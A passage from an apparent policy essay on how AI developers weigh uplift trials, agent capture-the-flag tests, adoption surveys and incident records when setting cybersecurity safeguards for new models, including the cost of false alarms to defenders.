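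Low adoption isn't good evidence of low risk, because adoption can rise quickly once somebody packages the model in an easy tool, as happened with ARTEX. If a careful survey found that only 2% of hackers had used agents, there might be few agent attacks that month, but the result would at best show that the developer has some time left. Low adoption can be part of the case for lighter safeguards if a trial has already shown that the uplift is small, but it can't replace the trial.

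### Trials take too long

The newest models in RAND's trial were nine months old by the time RAND published it. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) also found that, as of July 2025, only one of seven developers had reported a trial of its own. That developer was Anthropic, whose trial concerned bioweapons and had only 8 to 10 people in each group.

A release can't wait for a trial, so this proposal uses agent tests to set the initial precautions and the trial results to decide later whether to keep them. A slow trial would leave unnecessary restrictions in place for longer, which gives the developer a reason to run it quickly and make it large enough to be conclusive.

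Trials would be faster if they all used the same tasks, because researchers could reuse results from people who had worked without AI. Aguirre and colleagues recommend standard uplift benchmarks for cyberattacks and tools for collecting the data. Suppose 200 novices have already attempted a standard task without AI and 30% succeeded. To test a new model, researchers recruit 80 more and give it to 60 of them. If 48% of those 60 succeed and the other 20 do about as well as the earlier 200, the researchers can pool all 220 people who worked without AI. The margin of error for the difference in success rates is then about 14 percentage points, compared with 21 if they had split the 80 evenly and ignored the old results.

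The combined comparison is no longer fully random, because the 200 earlier participants may differ from the new ones. The 20 new people without AI are a check on this, but a group that small would reveal only a large difference. The tasks also have to stay secret, or new models will learn the solutions from the internet.

Aguirre and colleagues also want regulators to require developers to report how much uplift their models provide. Without standard tasks and a minimum sample size, that requirement could produce many small trials with no significant results. A regulator should ask for the confidence interval and the smallest gain the trial could have detected.

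### Agent tests raise too many alarms

Most test targets have planted weaknesses and no defenders, so if agent tests trigger precautions every time, developers may restrict models that pose little danger.

The problem gets worse as models improve. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's score on one capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and the company began planning as if each new model could reach High. That was sensible, but a test that nearly every model passes provides little information. If 99% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones would pass, the likelihood ratio is 1.65, and a pass raises the official's estimate that a model is dangerous from 30% to only 41%, which makes the test almost as uninformative as the survey.

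Developers should therefore replace a test as a trigger once most new models pass it. The new test could use targets without planted flaws or include active defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues recommend. Until a better test exists, developers should still respond to a pass with cheap precautions such as monitoring, which the cost formula justifies even at low probabilities. A long delay should require results from a harder test or a trial.

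### Incidents come too late

Nobody should wait for a billion-dollar attack to learn that a model is dangerous. In this scheme, incident records can be a reason to tighten safeguards but never to relax them, even if they show no incidents. They help catch mistakes in the other evidence. For example, if tests predicted little danger but attackers then used the model to break into dozens of companies, the tests missed something.

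Google DeepMind gives incidents more influence than this. When it assesses the remaining risk of a model that has crossed a threshold, it may consider how often people have tried to misuse models at that level, and a low rate can justify weaker safeguards. This works for an ability that many public models have had for years. But attempts to misuse a new ability may be rare only because no earlier model had it, in which case the low rate would not help predict what criminals will do next.

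Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and security companies combine their records by building a widely accessible database of correlations between AI misuse and malicious activity. Developers could enter the times and methods of suspicious sessions, and security companies could enter those of break-ins. A match would connect an attacker's prompts to an actual victim. The database would have to hide customers' identities, and if it were widely accessible, criminals could read it too and learn which habits get them caught. The correlations also wouldn't show whether the attacks would have failed without AI.

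### False alarms keep AI from defenders

The people who protect power grids, water systems and open-source software have "faced severe resource shortages", as Anthropic (2026) wrote when it launched a programme to give them frontier models, engineers and free security scans. Delaying a new model unnecessarily deprives them of help. If the model would let them fix 200 more flaws a week, a six-week delay leaves 1,200 flaws open that they could have fixed. Attackers who already have another capable model can use that time to look for the same flaws.

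This drawback is a good reason to restrict a model selectively instead of withholding it from everyone. A developer can give vetted defenders early access and keep stronger safeguards on the public version. But vetting favours large organisations. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or the only IT worker at a small hospital, probably needs the help most but may not have the paperwork to prove who they are.

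How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what competitors do. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 partly because it believes that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. If an equally capable model is already public, a delay prevents little harm and still denies defenders access. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and then nobody takes precautions. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. That at least lets a government see when the industry as a whole has passed a risk threshold, even if no company will admit to passing it alone.

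Developers could also measure how much their precautions hinder defenders. They know how many defenders applied for restricted access, how long each one waited and how many they turned down. Publishing those figures would let outsiders check whether a precaution is worth the harm to defenders. That harm is currently at least as hard to estimate as the uplift the precaution guards against.
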